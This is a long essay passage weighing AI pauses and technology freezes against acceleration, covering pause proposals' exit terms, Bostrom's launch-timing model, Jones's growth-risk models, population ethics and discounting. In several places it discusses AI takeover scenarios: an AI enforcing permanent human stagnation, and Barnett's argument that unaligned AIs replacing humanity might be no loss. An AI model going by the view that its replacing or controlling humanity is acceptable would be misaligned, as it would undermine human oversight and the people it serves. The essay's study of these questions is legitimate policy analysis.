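People who adopt a pause can address Barnett's worry about proof by tying the end of the pause to a condition that requires less than proof, instead of to a date. Regulators license drugs and aircraft on evidence well short of certainty. The world could lift a pause once there was broad agreement that the new systems were safe, or that the remaining risk was worth taking. A condition would also remove the fixed deadline at which Bostrom's swimmer loses his nerve.

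This answer is good but incomplete. Someone still has to judge whether the condition has been met, and the swimmer's reluctance can return then, because one more year of testing will always seem like a small delay. In Bostrom's model of choosing a launch date, a policy that responds to safety tests does better than a fixed delay, but he adds that the value of the tests depends on decision-makers being willing to act on the results.

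A second reply is that a very long AI pause might need a police state, but people would not put up with one. States forced to choose between tyranny and lifting the pause would almost certainly lift it, so the likely failure would be a pause that collapsed too early. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a worldwide tyranny, and large data centres are at present no harder to control. Barnett answers that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that governments have grown in size and scope over the past two centuries.

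An agreement to restrict AI research might also reduce the need for surveillance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) share Barnett's concern about falling costs. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would compound to about 60,000 over ten years. They propose stopping the research that drives this decline. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work without monitoring everyone's laptop. They admit that another way of building AI that needs far less computing power would defeat the agreement.

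If those numbers are right, Barnett's police state looks avoidable for some decades. The claim that states would choose freedom over a pause is less certain, because they may never face a single choice between the two. Each new inspection power might seem a smaller sacrifice than abandoning the pause that year. In a freeze on all technology, new inventions would not make computing cheaper, so surveillance need not keep tightening. But inspectors would have to watch far more than one small profession from the start.

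Barnett uses American nuclear power to show how a technology can stall indefinitely, but the example also shows that a long stop doesn't have to end in ruin. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Its actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Heavy regulation made new plants uneconomic and probably slowed growth somewhat, yet the country kept getting richer through its other industries, with no dictatorship or collapse. People could live comfortably with a long stop in AI too.

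The nuclear example is better evidence that a ban on AI could become permanent than that a general freeze could, because a general freeze would leave no other industries to supply the missing progress. The example also covers only about fifty years. For a halt to last a thousand years, each generation would need to persuade the next that it was worth keeping, and a police state would probably not survive that long if its elite had stopped believing in it.

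This makes a thousand-year tyranny less likely, but it offers little comfort to anyone worried about permanent loss. If a halt lasted because people consented to it, they would see no reason to end it, whereas people made miserable by a halt would have a motive to do so.

### The exit terms of current proposals

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 range from a two-week wait to a treaty with no end date. All of them concern only AI.

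Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes the shortest wait. Two months after calling for slower progress, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a legal limit on how fast AI can be used to improve its successors. He has in mind a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has meanwhile voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. "For the first 14 days after training each model" that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

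Such a wait ends without anyone having to decide that it is over, so it is about as far from a permanent halt as a restriction can be. A legislature would have to act to lengthen it, as Germany did with its three months. The delay is also small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of models after AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would add up to twelve weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days would add up to between twelve and eighteen months.

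Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Like a pause by a leading company, this pause would not bind a rival, so it would have little chance of becoming permanent unless the negotiations succeeded.

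Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute intend their proposed agreement to last "until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest that the conditions for lifting it might include that the field of AI alignment, which works on making AI pursue the goals people intend, has "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems". Other conditions might include an established consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

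This standard is much easier to meet than a demand for proof, though the proposal leaves the details open and every added requirement gives somebody another reason to wait. The reason given for the length of the halt is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, so the plan is to prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it if they come to think that acceptable. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council in charge, partly because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. Fear could also end the halt, because leaders who suspected a secret project might decide to drop the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

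The strictest terms are in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's article on duration begins "The Treaty shall be of unlimited duration." A country may withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". During those months it must transfer its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to approved control, or "render them permanently inoperable". After it leaves, the remaining members may still take action against it, including military action as a last resort, if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Withdrawal therefore does not restore a country's freedom to develop what the treaty forbids.

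Changing the treaty from within is no easier. Members formally consider an amendment only if a third of them support it, and it takes effect only when "accepted by all State Parties (with no negative votes)". A single government could keep the ban in place even if all the others wanted to end it. The drafters made this procedure rigid to protect the limits from short-term pressure, but it would be just as hard to change them when there was a well-founded case for resuming. Members would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working, but it would continue even if they agreed on nothing.

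The technical rules are more flexible. A fifteen-member Executive Council could change the limits on training runs, the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research by majority vote. Meetings would require only ten members, so six votes could be enough. The council could gradually loosen the restrictions if its technical staff proposed it, but it could not abandon the treaty's purpose without an amendment.

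The draft contains no plan for resuming development. Its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which suggests that conditions might change, but no article describes the conditions under which development could resume. The drafters left this out deliberately. They thought that agreeing on how AI should eventually continue would be another difficult step, and that countries could agree to stop the race without it and negotiate a way forward separately.

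Governments could still amend the treaty, leave it or let it fall apart. The annotations to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledge that treaties of unlimited duration do not necessarily last forever. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

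## The view that delay is costly because living people die waiting

Everyone now alive would die during a century-long freeze, but the astronomical waste calculation gives those deaths little weight because it treats people as replaceable. On a person-affecting view, those deaths are nearly all of the harm the freeze does.

Bostrom accepted in 2003 that his conclusion would need changing for anyone who held such a view. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling other galaxies, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. With a world population of six billion, that would be a huge disaster, but he placed it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one urgent cause among several.

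He thought it overconfident, though, to put the chance of living that long below about 1%, since a cure for ageing might come within decades. If people could turn vast resources into billions of years of experience with enlarged minds, even a 1% chance would be enormously valuable to them. Whether they could is unclear, and he remarked that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. People would lose that chance if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. A total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first.

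In 2003 he left it at that. His 2026 paper on superintelligence puts numbers on the trade-off.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation he will probably die soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

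His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate people would live for another 1 / 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

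(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% threshold is so high because people would gain 35 times as many years as they could lose. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%, or to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. The 97% figure is therefore not relevant to a reader who doubts that any technology will end ageing.

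For someone alive today, never launching advanced AI is much the same as living under an AI that halts technological progress but supplies existing medicine. Either way, the average person lives only another 40 years.

### Choosing a date

People could also launch later, after making the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety research lowers that probability at a continuous rate r. If the launch happens t years from now, the average person alive today can expect to live for another

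E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1 / r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or at zero if the number in the square brackets is 1 or less.

If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The number in the brackets is 0.5 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or about 2.68, and its natural logarithm is about 0.99. Dividing by r gives a wait of about 9.4 years. An immediate launch would give people 700 more years on average, and waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910. The 910-year average includes the fifth of them who would die of ordinary causes before the launch. The launch would still have about a 19% chance of killing everyone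 still alive.

The 19% comes from rearranging the formula, which shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), whatever it was at the start. With an initial risk of 80%, they would wait 13.8 years and launch at the same 19%. After that, another year of ordinary deaths takes away more expected life than another year of research saves. The wait is short both when research makes hardly any progress, because waiting achieves little, and when it makes very fast progress, because the risk soon falls far enough. Of the 49 combinations of risk and progress in Bostrom's basic table, 40 give a wait of less than ten years, and many of those give no wait.

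In this example, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people discount the future, valuing each year of life 3% less than the year before. The distant centuries of a long life then count for little, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait drops to 6.7 years, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

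Risk aversion lengthens the best wait again. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this reluctance with a utility function in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. When he takes the function's curvature from health economics research, the best wait becomes 8.4 years.

Only extreme assumptions produce waits as long as a human freeze on technology lasting several centuries. With a 3% discount rate, no improvement in the quality of life, an initial risk of 99% and research that reduces the risk by a thousandth each year, the best wait is 825 years. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about nine people out of the eight billion now alive would survive that long, so the wait is practically equivalent to never launching.

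Progress on safety is unlikely to be steady. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest just after they have a finished system, because they can test it directly, and that they slow down once they have solved the easier problems. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

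He also adds tests that give some information about the danger. At first, the true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch earlier after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In one of his eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Testing increases expected utility in all eight scenarios. The gains are all below 4%, partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

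### The two halts for people now alive

Bostrom does not apply his formula to a freeze on all technology, so the following is only an illustration. It assumes that everyone now alive faces a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, that a perfectly safe launch happens the day a human freeze ends, and that the launch never happens under AI-enforced stagnation.

The chance of surviving a 100-year freeze is then e^(−2.5), or about 8.2%. The average person lives about 37 years during the freeze, and the 8.2% chance of another 1,400 years adds 115 expected years, for a total of 152.

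| Halt | Chance of living to see its end | Expected years left | Risk of an immediate launch above which the halt is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a safe launch now | not applicable | 1,400 | not applicable |
| Human freeze, 20 years | 61% | 865 | 38% |
| Human freeze, 50 years | 29% | 430 | 69% |
| Human freeze, 100 years | 8.2% | 152 | 89% |
| Human freeze, 300 years | 0.06% | 41 | 97% |
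| AI-enforced stagnation | 0 | 40 | 97% |

Compared with immediate success, the average person now alive loses 1,360 years of life expectancy under stagnation and 1,248 under a 100-year freeze. Because the freeze eventually ends, it recovers 112 years, or about 8% of the loss under stagnation. The share recovered always equals the chance of living to see the end. By this measure, stagnation is about 9% worse than the freeze, whereas it was about fifty million times as bad when measured by lost galaxies.

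For people now alive, a 100-year freeze followed by a safe launch would mean longer lives than an immediate launch only if the immediate launch had more than an 89% chance of killing them. On the total view, by contrast, cutting the chance of permanent loss by about two in a hundred million is enough to justify the same delay.

Even the 8% is much too high, because a constant death rate means that people never become frailer with age. Economists call models with this assumption "perpetual youth" models. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which builds on one of them, calls it elegant but not fully realistic. At a constant rate, more than 600 million of the people now alive would survive a 100-year freeze. But the youngest of them would be 100 years old, and the longest documented human life lasted 122 years. Only people who were small children when the freeze began would have any chance of seeing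 it end, and nearly all of them would die first.

The few survivors might also have to wait longer. The illustration assumes superintelligence is ready on the day the freeze lifts, but after a real freeze, people would have to resume research where it stopped a century earlier. The end of a century-long freeze would therefore recover almost nothing for people now alive.

For short delays, the same simplification instead overstates the loss. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, well below the 2.5% in the model. If about 1% of the people now alive died each year over the next two decades, which is closer to the truth, the best wait in the earlier example would be about 17 years instead of 9.4. Realistic death rates therefore make a pause of ten or fifteen years less harmful than Bostrom's model implies, and a freeze of a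 hundred years more harmful.

These averages also leave out a conflict between people of different ages. A healthy 20-year-old might survive a 50-year freeze, but an 80-year-old would not. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore allow less delay. He also considers the idea that a life is complete at about 70, so living far beyond that age adds little. If that were right, the old would gain much less from an earlier launch, and the young would have more reason to protect the years they could already expect. He suspects that the idea appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year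 for excellent health.

Waiting for superintelligence would be much safer if medicine improved without it. Bostrom calculates that if people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years today. A ban on advanced AI alone would still allow such medical advances, but a freeze on all technological progress would not. A general freeze would therefore be much worse for people now alive than an AI pause of the same length.

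### How much of the loss is money

A freeze would also keep people poorer than they would otherwise be. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first models an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made up the 1%. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people become richer, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them. In the model, society should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

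If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling is worth the same, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, consumption needs to grow by only 57%, and society stops using the AI after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

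In a second model, people face a single risk of death when they adopt the AI. If the benefit of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to about 2% to 5% in return for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to between 3% and 7%. But if the AI also halves the yearly death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to between 25% and 30%. This is because a longer life offsets a risk of death directly, whereas extra money adds less and less to wellbeing.

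Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and discounts the future, so he does not take a person-affecting view. His options are to adopt the AI or do without it for good, so his limits apply to a choice between a gamble and stagnation. He accepts that delay may be best if it would lower the risk. Houlden extended the model to pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile.

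Jones's figures suggest that people now alive would lose far more from a freeze by missing out on new medicine than by missing out on higher incomes. Someone who expects technology to make people much richer but barely extend their lives therefore has a fairly weak case against waiting, even if they ignore future generations.

### Objections to counting only the living

Olle Häggström, whose earlier thinking about AI owes a great deal to Bostrom, was dismayed by Bostrom's 2026 paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that the paper considers only people alive today. The paper states this restriction openly and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls the statement a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour haste and then disown them as mere consequences of an assumption. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to study the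 effects on people alive today now and postpone the question of future generations.

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, where one commenter similarly predicted that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that this was plausible. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he holds all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies separately. He had planned to include an analysis based on reducing existential risk, but left it out because the paper was already too long.

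This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means we cannot conclude from the 97% threshold that a freeze would be a mistake, because the threshold leaves out the main reason for waiting.

Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way, they would have gambled everything on any slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The model does imply this. A generation with 40 years left should accept a 3% chance of reaching 1,400 if it counts only its own years of life, even if the other 97% is extinction. If any past generation had been offered that gamble and taken it, almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with that outcome, which most people would probably regard as a good reason to reject the view.

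The model also gives equal weight to two outcomes that few people would consider equal. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk of doom to mean the expected share of the population that a launch would kill, so a 19% chance that everybody dies counts the same as the certain death of 19% of the population. Jones makes the same simplification and notes that many people would disagree with it. If a fifth of humanity died, the survivors could still have descendants and carry on what the dead had cared about. Anybody who thinks extinction is worse for that reason values something besides the lifespans of people now alive.

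A different criticism accepts the focus on existing people but denies that they care mainly about living longer. They may also want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they can understand. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Telling them that they have misjudged their own interests would be paternalistic, and he does not favour paternalism that exposes them to a 95% risk of death.

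Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. In his paper, he expects concern for relatives and friends to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents. On the wish to understand the world, he replied on LessWrong that AI might help by explaining it better, and that most people already use devices they don't understand. He wrote that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in the separate analysis of existential risk.

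That last reply is a large concession. A person-affecting view can count a living person's wish for humanity to continue without counting any future people. If most people hold that wish strongly, a calculation on their behalf should allow longer waits than Bostrom's tables do. How much longer depends on how many years of their own lives they would give up for it, and the model has no parameter for that.

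Häggström's last objection concerns consent, which he complains the paper does not mention. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone took such a risk. Bostrom gave a partial answer on LessWrong, where a commenter had accused him of leaving the patient out of the decision about surgery. He replied that the patient presumably makes the final choice, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the decision whoever makes it. The number of years a launch would add or destroy is a separate question from who may order one. Likewise, a freeze would take the same number of years from an 80-year-old whether or not she had voted for it.

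How much the deaths of living people should count against a freeze depends on how one combines this view with the total view. Suppose someone adds the two together and gives each possible future life a billionth of the weight of a present one. Bostrom's biological estimate of 10³⁰ future lives would still count for as much as 10²¹ present ones, against a living population of about 10¹⁰, so the total view would decide almost everything. Bostrom's "moral parliament" works differently. Each ethical theory has delegates who bargain with the others, and no theory gets more seats for dealing in larger numbers. Delegates for people now alive could accept a ten-year pause if it made the launch much safer. They would resist a hundred-year freeze almost as strongly as a permanent one, because nearly everyone they represent would die during either.

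## Views on which permanent stagnation loses less, or delay loses more

Someone who gives no special weight to people now alive can still doubt that permanent stagnation is tens of millions of times as bad as a century's delay. That figure depends on four assumptions, all of which critics have questioned: that twice as many lives are worth twice as much, that nobody else would make good use of the stars, that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, and that a free humanity would last a very long time.

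### How much value one planet can hold

The earlier figure of 10¹⁷ lives under stagnation assumed ten billion people living on Earth at a time. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) assumed one billion, which gives 10¹⁶. Bostrom later estimated that the reachable universe could support around 10³⁵ biological lives. If value is proportional to the number of lives, stagnation preserves about one part in 10¹⁹ of the possible value.

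Stagnation loses a much smaller share of the value if each extra life adds less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Then 10¹⁶ lives are worth 16 units and 10³⁵ lives are worth 35, so stagnation loses 54% of the value.

The exact share depends on what humanity would otherwise have done. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses estimates by Newberry in which a civilisation that stays on Earth lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. The table assumes that humanity would still have this Earthbound future under stagnation, and that people live equally well everywhere.

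| Future without the halt | Lives | Share kept if value is proportional to lives | Share kept if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | all | all |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | one part in 10¹³ | 52% |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | one part in 10²² | 39% |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | one part in 10³¹ | 31% |

If humanity was never going to leave the Earth, stagnation prevents no lives and loses only the improvements that new technology would have made to them. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overconfident to rule out settling space, and point out that even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number of lives. Such a small chance matters much less if value has diminishing returns. On the logarithmic scale, it adds only about 0.002 units to the 14 that the Earth already provides.

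Several theories of population ethics give diminishing returns to adding people. On the average view, extra people add nothing unless their lives are better than the average, so stagnation loses only the rise in average quality of life. On "variable value" views, a new happy life matters a great deal when there are few people but less as the population grows, and total value may approach a ceiling. Someone might also care mainly about things that don't multiply with population, such as humanity's survival or the existence of great art, and think the millionth settled planet would add little to them.

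Stagnation could still lose a lot under a view with a ceiling, because the Earth's 10¹⁶ lives may fall well short of it. Suppose the value of N lives is N / (N + K), where K is the number of lives needed to reach half the maximum. Stagnation then keeps 99.99% of the possible value if K is 10¹², but only 0.01% if K is 10²⁰. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a moral view "easygoing" if it makes a nearly ideal future easy to achieve, and "fussy" if it doesn't. Stagnation would lose almost nothing only under a very easygoing view. They conclude in *No Easy Eutopia* that a plausible easygoing view is surprisingly hard to specify, even among views with a ceiling.

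The idea of diminishing returns also faces objections. A person born on a distant planet would enjoy life as much as anybody on Earth, and it is hard to see why strangers in other galaxies should make that life worth less. The idea has odd implications for suffering too. If the value of happiness levels off as numbers grow but the badness of suffering does not, a large enough civilisation does more harm than good, however happy most of its members are. If both level off, then in a crowded universe it hardly matters whether one more person is tortured.

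It is also hard to decide which lives to count. If the universe already contains 10⁴⁰ beings elsewhere, even 10³⁵ human lives would increase the total so little that the logarithmic curve is almost straight over that range. The value of humanity's contribution would again be nearly proportional to its size, and permanent stagnation would again lose almost all of it. Avoiding this result would require leaving aliens out of the count, which is awkward for an impartial theory.

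But treating value as proportional to lives also has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose people had to choose between a comfortable stagnation for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a future twenty times as large. On this view, the gamble is worth twice as much as the stagnation. If the larger future held 10³⁵ lives, people should give up the stagnation for a one-in-a-million-billion chance of reaching it. On the logarithmic scale, they should refuse unless the chance of success is above 46%, which most people would find much more sensible.

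Diminishing returns therefore matter a lot to someone choosing between a safe stagnation and a dangerous attempt at something better, but they do not strengthen the case against delay. A 100-year freeze puts about two in every hundred million galaxies out of reach, which on the logarithmic scale removes only about 2.5 parts in ten billion of the value. Stagnation loses about half the value on that scale instead of nearly all of it, but the loss from the freeze shrinks by a larger factor, so stagnation ends up about two billion times as bad.

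### What the AI does with the other stars

If humans stagnate, the stars will stay empty only if the AI doesn't use them either. Tegmark's Gatekeeper would presumably leave them alone, since its goal is to interfere as little as possible. A different AI might keep humans on Earth and send its own machines everywhere else. If those machines were conscious and had good lives, the total view would count their wellbeing the same as ours.

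In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that people who apply Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste to AI confuse existential risk with the risk of replacement by another form of life. After an asteroid strike the universe would be empty, but after an AI takeover it would probably contain an AI civilisation. Barnett concludes that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a human civilisation to one of unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that do not share human preferences.

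Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious, partly because consciousness has arguably evolved more than once, in humans and in octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could copy. He thinks AIs with strange goals could still have good lives, since fulfilling a wish for a paperclip might bring an AI satisfaction, just as fulfilling a wish for a luxury wristwatch might for a human, and the human's wish seems to him no nobler. Because developers train AIs largely on human writing, he also expects even unaligned ones to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

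Barnett also argues that a human future may be less valuable than Bostrom's figures suggest. Few people are total utilitarians, and hardly anyone wants to fill the universe with happy strangers. He expects humans who controlled advanced AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, and to leave much of nature untouched. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious AIs were cheaper to run.

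Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes and disagrees with, is much less confident. He distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it wants good things, two questions that are easy to confuse. An AI could deserve kindness and still fill the galaxies with something worthless. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to companies is as accurate as the common comparison to children, who may be left to find their own way. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe pursuing something like profit might create value, but we shouldn't assume it would. He also doubts that much value would arise as a by-product, because nothing in such a civilisation would be aiming at it.

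Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In one example, people simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilisation much like ours, test whether its members are kind, and hand them control. He would prefer this to a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that shares human preferences. He roughly guessed that the value of such successors could make up for about 25% of what humanity would lose by building unaligned AI, but added that further thought might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

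Let a be the value of the AI's civilisation as a fraction of the value that a free humanity would have created. Stagnation then loses 1 − a of the future, ignoring the little that remains on the Earth. If a is 25%, stagnation loses 75%, which is more than 37 million times what a 100-year freeze loses in galaxies. Even if a were 99%, stagnation would lose 500,000 times as much as the freeze. The two losses are equal only if a is about two parts in a hundred million below 1, so a moderate value for a barely affects the comparison. But someone who agrees with Barnett that a could be 1 or more has no reason based on total wellbeing to regret the stagnation.

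The fraction could also be negative, since empty galaxies would be better than galaxies full of intelligent machines if most of the machines suffered. A commenter on Barnett's essay suggested that fear and stress might be useful to such machines, which would spend far more of their time working than consuming.

Another commenter objected that humans should keep control even if they think AI civilisations are probably as good as their own, because they could hand over the stars later, once they understood more. Barnett replied that this gives arbitrary weight to human values. He said that everyone now alive will be replaced anyway, by later humans or by AIs, and that waiting is not a neutral choice. A third participant said that keeping control is useful only if the people who have it later make reasonable decisions. This seems right, but it applies to whoever has control, and an AI that has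 decided what to do with the stars may never reconsider.

Barnett's argument fits AI-enforced stagnation less well than it fits AI in general. He relies on AIs absorbing human ideas of value, but an AI that forbids people from ever developing has at least one goal that nearly all people would reject. That is some evidence, though not strong, that its other goals might conflict with human values too.

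### Counting later lives for less

Discounting narrows the gap much more than either of these arguments. At 1% a year, a good future that starts after a 100-year freeze keeps 37% of the value it would have if it started now, and one that starts after a 300-year freeze keeps 5%.

Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the yearly discount rate. Call the discounted value of uninterrupted progress V, and the discounted value of staying at today's level forever S. Stagnation loses V − S. A freeze of D years provides the first D years of today's level, followed by the whole of the good future shrunk by the factor e^(−ρD). Its value is therefore

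S × (1 − e^(−ρD)) + V × e^(−ρD),

and subtracting this from V gives a loss of

(1 − e^(−ρD)) × (V − S).

A delay loses a fraction 1 − e^(−ρD) of what permanent stagnation would lose. This fraction does not depend on how good the future would have been or how fast it would have improved.

| Discount rate per year | 50-year freeze | 100-year freeze | 300-year freeze | 1,000-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
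| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 3% | 78% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a freeze of three centuries is almost as bad as a permanent halt, partly because discounting greatly reduces the loss from a permanent halt. Together, 10³⁵ people living ten thousand years from now would count for about four billionths of one person today. Distant galaxies therefore have almost no effect on the calculation, and both halts lose mainly the improvements of the next few centuries.

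Economists routinely use discount rates of several percent a year, for example to value the harm from climate change. Thorstad explains in *High risk, low reward* that they do this partly because money loses value, goods wear out, and a promised benefit may never arrive. These practical reasons do not imply that a later life matters less. That claim depends on pure time preference, the view that a benefit counts for less simply because it comes later.

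One argument for pure time preference appeals to partiality. Most people think parents may favour their own children over strangers, and a generation might likewise favour the people closest to it in time. Another argument is that if every future life counts fully, and there may be 10³⁵ of them, people today might have to give up nearly everything they have for their successors. Few would accept a morality that required this.

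Many philosophers still reject the view because they can't see how coming later could make a benefit matter less. Its consequences over long periods are also hard to accept. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life in Rome two thousand years ago would outweigh 485 million lives today.

Partiality doesn't really support a constant discount rate either. People may care more about their grandchildren than about descendants in the year 5000, but hardly anyone cares more about descendants in 5000 than about those in 5100. A rate that matched these attitudes would start fairly high and fall towards zero. A freeze would then seriously harm the people closest to us, as it does on the person-affecting view, but the permanent loss of everything later would again count heavily. Only someone who applies a constant rate of around 1% for centuries can say that a long freeze is nearly as bad as permanent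 stagnation.

### If the danger never passes

High extinction risk can shrink the future in the same way without any preference for the present. Thorstad asks what humanity's future is worth if each century carries the same chance of extinction, r, and each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i. Adding up the expected value of every century gives

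v × (1 − r) / r.

The whole future is worth four centuries if r is 20%, which is close to some published estimates for this century, and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%.

A permanent halt loses less if civilisation was going to end soon anyway. Persistent risk also limits the value of preventing extinction in Thorstad's model, although people who think extinction is likely usually take this as a reason to prioritise preventing it. In the model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, because the same danger returns in the next.

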